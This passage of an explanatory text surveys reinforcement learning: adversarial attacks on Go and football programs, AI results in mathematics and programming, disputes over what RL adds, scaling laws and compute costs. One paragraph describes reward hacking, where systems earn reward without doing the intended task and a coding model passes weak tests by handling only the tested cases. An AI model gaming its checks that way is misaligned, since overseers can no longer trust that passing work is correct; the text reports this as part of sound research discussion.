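Programs for other games have similar weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes an automated search for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong program for simulated football. The search groups situations by which of 160 zones of the pitch the ball is in. It repeatedly changes the positions of the ball and players, and saves the situations in which TiZero does much worse than a reference program would from the same start. One weakness it found involved the offside rule.

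In theory, self-play could rule out such defeats. Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss have a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, if the players take turns going first. Self-play sometimes approaches that strategy in small games. In Go it evidently falls far short, because a program that trains only against itself never encounters most of the odd positions that a hostile opponent could create.

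### Attempts to repair the programs

Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several members of the original team, tested three defences in 2024. They trained a new adversary against each repaired program.

| Defence | What changed | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions | KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds | The researchers trained an adversary, trained KataGo to resist it, and did this nine times | 81% |
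| A different network | A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly, replaced the usual kind of network | 78% |

The extra training helped against the attacks it covered. The original adversary rarely beat the version of KataGo that had practised on ring positions. But each time, an attacker that could train against the repaired program found another way to beat it. The results for the new network suggest that the weakness doesn't come from one quirk of the old design.

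Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands why one ring was captured can usually spot the next, even in a different shape. The defended programs seem to have learned the specific examples in their training but not the general idea.

Go is about as favourable a case as defenders could get, because its rules are exact, practice games are unlimited and programs beat human players by an enormous margin. Training an adversary takes a great many games against the program, so a company running the program could limit access to it, or stop using it after a suspicious string of losses. Those measures wouldn't have been enough against Pelrine, who needed only to read the records of games the adversary had already won.

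## Mathematics, code and the discovery of algorithms

The most impressive AI results of 2026 come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. A correct proof stays correct even if the system that found it is unreliable, whereas a Go program that has beaten champions can still lose to an opponent who finds a weakness in its play.

### Algorithms as games

AlphaTensor (2022), by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. This operation takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it requires more additions. His method also works when each entry is itself a large matrix, and it then saves time because multiplying large matrices takes far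 longer than adding them.

AlphaTensor represents the problem as a three-dimensional block of numbers showing which products contribute to which entries of the answer. For 4×4 matrices, the block has 16 × 16 × 16 cells. On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, which together describe one multiplication and where its result goes. The game subtracts that contribution from the block and ends when every cell is zero. Every finished game gives a correct algorithm, and because the player loses a point for each move, the algorithm with the fewest multiplications scores highest.

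AlphaTensor played this game with a version of AlphaZero's network and tree search. With 16 entries in each list and five possible values for each entry, there are more than $10^{33}$ possible moves, so the network proposes a few promising ones instead of rating them all. The designers also made practice problems by adding up random moves, which gives a block with a known solution.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor cut the count for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a conventional search to remove one more multiplication from one of its 5×5 methods. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has language models rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, found a way to multiply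 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, without any RL on the problem itself.

AlphaDev (2023), by Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind, treated short sorting routines in a similar way. The player builds a program one processor instruction at a time and earns reward for sorting test inputs correctly and quickly. AlphaDev's routine for three items had 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. Long sorts call these small routines repeatedly. DeepMind reported speedups of up to 70% on short lists and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items, and a widely used C++ library adopted the new code. But the lead over human programmers was small, and Cassio Neri soon published a shorter and faster three-item routine.

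### A proof checker that hands out rewards

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton used as their main example, treats finding a proof as a similar game. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The state is the list of statements still to prove. An action is a tactic, a line of code that might apply a known theorem or split the problem into cases. Lean either rejects the line or returns whatever remains to prove, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it judges the state by the hardest part.

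A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practice on. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, and a proof that a mistranslated statement is false is still a valid proof. When it faced a very hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and trained on them before returning to the original.

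At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five students solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

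### Four answers to one question

Most language models learn mathematics from a simpler kind of reward. For each training problem, the model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training raises the probability of the above-average answers. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024.

Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. The correct answer is 24.

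1. The model writes four solutions, which end in 24, 18, 12 and 20.
2. The checker compares the final numbers with 24 and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The average reward $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, or about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others.
4. Training adjusts the model's connection strengths to make the first solution more likely and the other three less likely.

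Suppose the model starts with a 25% chance of giving each answer, and one update multiplies each probability by $e^{0.1A_i}$ and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The probability of the correct answer rises to 29.6%, and that of each wrong answer falls to 23.5%.

If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A rare success has a large effect. For example, the only correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9.

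Every token in a solution receives the same advantage, so the blame problem from the stick game recurs. If the model reached 24 through mistakes that cancelled out, training reinforces those mistakes too. A proof checker gives a better training signal here because it rejects any proof with an invalid step.

### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and people graded the proofs. A few students solved all six problems, so the models' results were excellent but not superhuman.

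The evidence from programming that year was stronger. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September, the best human team solved 11 of 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, though it needed nine submissions for the hardest one, and Google's solved 10, including one that no human team solved.

In 2026, the comparison for AI models widened from contestants to everyone who had ever tried a problem. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on 6 October, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of them came from a simple prompt to a model. The results included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model failed to solve.

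Later that month OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The player sets $n$ on-off switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must match. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$, even if it is faster than trying every combination. Anthropic (2026) also disproved this in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with an algorithm that one of its internal Claude models discovered. The algorithm also counts all the solutions. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. When $n$ is 100, for example, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is about a thousand, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

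OpenAI's algorithm will not help anyone solve real puzzles faster, however. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the better of its two versions tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. The discovery overturned a belief about what is possible in principle, whereas AlphaDev produced small but usable savings.

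Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Its truth puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

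No one could check the proof by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools confirmed it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Alpöge and Claude didn't choose the formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described.

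These results establish the performance claim for some mathematical problems about as firmly as anything could. They are weaker evidence for the growth claim. Going from an olympiad silver medal to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months is very fast, but there is no common unit for measuring their difficulty, so nobody can say whether the progress was exponential.

### How much of this is RL?

RL clearly accounted for much of AlphaTensor's success. Its network learned from its own attempts, without human text, although tree search helped the program choose moves. RL's contribution is harder to isolate in the systems of 2025 and 2026. At the programming contest, Google used several copies of its model, which proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and built on one another's attempts. A weaker model with the same arrangement might also have done quite well.

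The Riemann proof also involved an expert. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he and Claude were combining two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right analogous situation. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe". His timeline of the advances starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends on 16 November. Anthropic had reported that an earlier attempt by Claude at the hypothesis failed but produced a new result about the zeta function. The proof is therefore evidence of what a strong model can do when it works with a specialist and builds on another company's discovery. OpenAI's results, which came from simple prompts, are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance.

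To isolate the effect of RL, a laboratory would have to test the same model on the same problems before and after RL, with equal inference compute, tools and human help. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison for these proofs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a small scale with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

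In these experiments, RL depended heavily on pretraining. With a small computing budget, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because RL couldn't make up for weak pretraining. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models compared.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, started a dispute about what RL adds. They compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more. The researchers concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

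The usual measure is pass@$N$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. A hypothetical two-problem test shows how RL could move pass@1 and pass@$N$ in opposite directions.

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
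|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 55% |

Here RL more than doubled the model's ordinary score but nearly destroyed its ability to solve problem B. If the model's chance of solving B had instead risen from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1024 would have gone up and RL would have seemed to create a new ability.

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that many attempts give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked 1,024 numbers at random would hit the right one 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and on that measure the RL-trained models stayed ahead. (Yue and colleagues had read through some of the solutions to hard problems to rule out guessing,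 but only a small sample.)

Other researchers changed the training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the base model failed at however often it tried. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual functions that alter a string of text, then used RL on problems that required applying two functions in a row. The model could then handle longer chains of functions, which looks like a new skill made from old ones.

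*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) found both patterns. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 answers to each, for a total of about 1.6 million answers. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported, in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024.

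On BoxNet, a task that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose on BoxNet, but its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark. So the effect of RL depends on the model, the training problems and the test.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at how Qwen solved 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. On average it used 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to that question. On one programming question, for example, all 16 answers before RL compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of those after RL used a faster binary search.

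That doesn't prove the strategies were new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues' explanation doesn't require new strategies. In their mathematical model, a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes it more likely to pick strategies that worked on similar training problems. This helps on a new problem if one of those strategies works there, and hurts if RL has suppressed all the strategies that do.

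Chess lets researchers examine individual moves. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Pass@1 kept rising with more RL, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

The evidence so far supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary mathematics problems after short training, and their critics on tasks where the base model almost always fails. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking RL never makes anything possible that was impossible before. But a model that would need a million attempts to find a proof can't find it in practice, and raising its chances to one in ten looks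 a lot like giving it a new ability.

Small gains may also add up. Once a model solves one kind of problem reliably, it may start to solve slightly harder ones occasionally, which gives RL something new to reinforce. Self-play works this way. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Silver described how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. The program started from random play, so RL and search must have created its skill rather than brought out skill it already had. Testing whether language models can keep improving in the same way would require much longer training runs than the 200 steps of Cheng and colleagues.

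### Why checking matters, and where it is missing

A good checker also reduces the practical importance of this dispute. If a model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, a mathematician with Lean can keep running it until a proof passes. RL saves computing power by making success more frequent, but the mathematician gets a proof either way. A lawyer has no such checker to find the one excellent contract among a thousand drafts, so in law the model's success on the first attempt is almost all that matters.

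Automatic checkers also suit RL because models learn to exploit any gap between the reward and what people want, and a strict checker narrows that gap. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many of which describe systems that earned their reward without doing the intended task. A coding model can pass weak tests by writing a program that handles only the tested cases. Lean leaves much less room for this, although a model could still prove the wrong thing if the formal statement contained a mistake.

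*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that most tasks have no exact checker. For these tasks, developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. This makes chatbots more helpful, but the scores are noisy and can reflect the mistakes of the people who made the comparisons. Silver and Sutton propose rewarding measured outcomes to remove this limit.

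Skill learned on checkable tasks doesn't reliably transfer to other tasks either. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models the same mathematics training, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and coding. The 2025 olympiad results are more encouraging, because the problems required written proofs, which are harder to mark than a final number. OpenAI's researchers credited their result to advances in general-purpose RL and longer thinking, but they didn't publish the method.

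Even mathematics includes work that no program can assess. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is clear or instructive. Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version of the Riemann proof from Claude came to over 250,000 pages, and he released only the code. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks confirm the theorem without explaining the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the earlier quasi-Riemann proof as an exception among recent AI proofs because human experts had explained it.

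OpenAI relied on people to explain much of its result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead this effort, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group rewrote it before its release. They still planned to write a proof that people could follow from beginning to end and to meet in 2027 to go through it.

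## Experiments on how performance grows with computing power

Researchers measure how fast performance grows by training many versions of a system with different amounts of computing power and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the scores. A single match or proof can't show this rate of growth. If the scaling law holds beyond the range they tested, they can use it to predict how well a system would score with more computing power.

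### Two hundred Hex players

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex using AlphaZero's method. Hex players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules work on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the game's difficulty by using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He also varied the size of the network and the length of training. Training took about 500 GPU-hours, very little by an AI company's standards.

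On every board, the best programs played randomly when trained with very little compute. Past a certain point, their Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until the programs played perfectly. In that range, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Each extra row on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger ones.

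The two-thirds figure also arises in a simple game of chance. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex program has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and the player with the best strategy wins. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

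Jones also varied how much the trained programs searched before each move. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

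*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. Because Elo is logarithmic, a straight line in Elo is a power law in playing strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains. A 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1, so Jones's 500 points multiply the odds of winning by $10^{500/400}$, or about 18. If training compute grew exponentially, a Hex program's odds against a fixed opponent would also grow exponentially until the program played perfectly.

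Scaling laws are harder to find in games without an opponent. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings, they had every pair of programs play the same 1,024 generated levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

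The Google DeepMind team then tested the forecasts on larger runs. At ten times the compute used to fit them, the forecasts were within 45 points of the results. At a hundred times, both programs fell about 80 points short of the forecasts, and in Craftax the last tenfold increase brought only around half the expected gain. The large Craftax run still scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it used about 34 times as much game experience.

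A formula fitted to the raw game scores did much worse, especially in Craftax. The Craftax program first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting when it learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. For a while, a smaller network did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL problem.

### An S-shaped law for language models

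An exam score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in exam scores has to bend eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $C$ is the compute spent on RL, in GPU-hours.
- $R(C)$ is the pass rate after that much RL. The researchers measured it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.
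- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The longest run took 100,000 of them, to train a model with 8 billion parameters (connection strengths) on mathematics problems. For that run the fit gave $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. After 50,000 GPU-hours, the share of the possible gain achieved was

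$$\frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.93$$

and after 100,000 it was 0.98. If the model had started at a pass rate of 30% (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would have reached 62.1% at the halfway point and 63.7% at the end. The second 50,000 GPU-hours would have bought 1.6 percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first half of this run, and the second half followed it closely. The curve correctly put the ceiling near 65%. A power law also described the first half well, but it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

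That ceiling applies to one model and one training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a ceiling of 71% and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Some methods that looked best with little compute did worse with a lot.

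So an S-curve for one system doesn't mean the whole field is about to level off. Researchers can start a new curve with a better method or a larger model, and a series of S-curves can keep rising for a long time. But the formula doesn't predict how often researchers will find better methods.

### Straight lines and the role of pretraining

The ceiling is hard to estimate unless a run is long enough to approach it. Shen and colleagues, whose chess experiments tested how to divide compute between pretraining and RL, mostly had shorter runs. The middle of an S-curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so they used a simpler formula:

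$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the number of points that each tenfold increase in that compute adds. They fitted this line to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

Models that were better at predicting human moves at the end of pretraining scored higher after any given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied RL to versions of a billion-parameter language model from 14 stages of its pretraining on mathematical text. A company that wants more from RL may therefore have to pay for more pretraining as well.

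Much larger models also show straight-line trends. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's model improved on its training problems in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and improved smoothly on problems it hadn't seen.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models on mathematics and proposed a third formula in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. In this formula, the error rate follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If it removed a fifth, an error rate of 60% would fall to 48%, then 38%, then 31%. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage of extra size began to shrink beyond 32 billion parameters.

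| Formula | Effect of each tenfold increase in RL compute | Behaviour in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | Large near the midpoint, then smaller and smaller | Levels off at the ceiling $A$ |
| Straight line in log compute | The same number of points | Passes 100%, so it must fail at some point |
| Power law in errors | The same fraction of remaining errors | Approaches 100% |

Cheng and colleagues compared the first two formulas by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The fitted curves were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the performance of the model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while that of the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off like the S-curve. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning tests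 than for mathematics. Forecasts for a thousandfold increase in compute deserve very little trust if it is hard to choose the right formula for a doubling.

### Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking

A model can use more compute after training by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's first model of this kind was o1, released in 2024. Two charts published with it show how more RL and more thinking affected its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used these charts to argue that improving a language model with RL takes a great deal of compute.

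In the charts, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times as much inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with roughly 100 times as much RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the compute.

Ord's figure of 10,000 is a round number. A gain of 33 points from a hundredfold increase in compute is 16.5 points per factor of ten, and at that rate a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute. Another OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, supports Ord's figure better. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, the score on a version of the exam rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per factor of ten.

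Ord also compared the models at different lengths of reasoning. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which fits the rule that ten times as much RL improves performance as much as three times as much thinking. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. But this second comparison is weak evidence, because Ord assumed, without knowing, that GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3.

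*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a plausible reason why RL should be so inefficient. Late in pretraining, each token of text still gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit, which makes the feedback 30,000 times sparser. Longer tasks widen this gap. The model gets a full bit only from problems it solves about half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average attempt gives only 0.08 bits.

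These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warned against reading too much into them. A bit recording whether a proof worked may be far more useful to a model than one recording the exact wording of an internet comment. Ord guessed that RL would continue to produce great depth in the skills it targets but much less breadth than pretraining. Tan and colleagues' results fit that guess, since their mathematics training brought only marginal gains in coding and science and made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

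### What another tenfold increase costs

Early gains from RL required little extra compute because developers used so little RL. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on pretraining. Ord's calculation shows that multiplying such a small share of compute by ten hardly changes the total. In the table, pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL compute rises tenfold in every row.

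| RL before | RL after | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Once RL costs as much as pretraining, increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. After that, the total rises almost as fast as spending on RL. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading companies were close behind. He expected RL to produce perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further gains stopped being cheap.

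More RL could still be worth buying after that point, because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone uses the model. Suppose RL and pretraining cost the same. By Ord's rule, ten times as much RL improves the model as much as making its answers three times as long. The extra RL adds 4.5 times the current training bill, while the longer answers add twice the current cost of running the model. RL is therefore cheaper if the company spends more than 2.25 times as much on running the model as on training it. For another tenfold increase in RL, the threshold rises to 22.5 times the original training bill.

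Each jump between early GPT models took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord's most discouraging estimate is that an equal jump from RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

The millionfold figure depends on the assumption that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, for which Ord cites Jones and the research organisation Epoch AI. But in Jones's experiments with Hex programs, each tenfold increase in training was worth 15 times more inference, so a hundredfold increase was worth only 225 times more. Using 225 instead of 1,000 reduces the millionfold figure to about 50,000-fold. That is still far out of reach for a company whose RL already costs as much as its pretraining,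 but these estimates depend heavily on a few uncertain conversion rates.

### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, this often seems more efficient than giving it more RL. It also agreed that RL unlocks harder tasks largely by teaching models to use long answers well. But it thought Ord had too little data for the 10,000-fold figure, and it expected the costs to fall.

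The OpenAI charts contain only a few points, and the o1 chart in Ord's original post had no numbers on the compute axis, though a labelled copy in his later version confirms the hundredfold range. More importantly, the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's example, RL would need a hundredfold increase in compute instead of a 10,000-fold one, the same as inference. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't establish that OpenAI could get the same improvement.

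OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small share of the total cost. Epoch AI thought RL methods had probably improved considerably since then, partly through better and more varied practice tasks.

More data supports the argument about falling costs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that, overall, the cost of a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range using a large collection of prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

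Several changes contribute to this. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, better software uses each chip more efficiently, and newer chips do more calculations per dollar. Training can also teach models to reason more briefly. Meta penalized long thinking when it trained Muse Spark, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. It then began to use longer answers again and improved further.

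At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI warned that costs might start to fall more slowly. There is probably a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent, and small models that imitate large ones tend to be brittle in ways that don't show up on benchmarks.

Both arguments can be right. The price of existing capabilities is falling exponentially, and the evidence for this trend is stronger than for any exponential trend in capability itself. But someone who always wants the newest capability will still pay the high starting price each time.

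The models of 2026 show that rapid progress continued after Ord's article, but they don't settle the disagreement because their developers haven't published how much of the improvement came from RL, pretraining, better methods or longer thinking.

### Exponential spending and steady gains

Ord's numbers are a simple example of how exponential growth in compute can produce linear growth in a score. A gain of 60 points from a 10,000-fold increase in compute is 15 points for each tenfold increase.

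| RL compute | Score | Extra compute for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
| 10 | 35% | 9 |
| 100 | 50% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 9,000 |

The last 15 points took 1,000 times as much compute as the first 15. If a company's RL compute grew tenfold every year, its score would rise by 15 points a year, which would look like steady progress on a chart even though compute was growing exponentially. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the score would rise by 6 points a year, and the full 60-point rise would take ten years.

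Better methods raise the score in the same way as more chips. If researchers also tripled what they get from each unit of compute every year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold and the score would rise by about 13 points a year. A single threefold improvement adds only about 7 points, because it is roughly half an order of magnitude. Sustaining the yearly gain therefore requires both methods and compute to keep improving at the same proportional rate, and growth in compute depends on supplies of chips and electricity.

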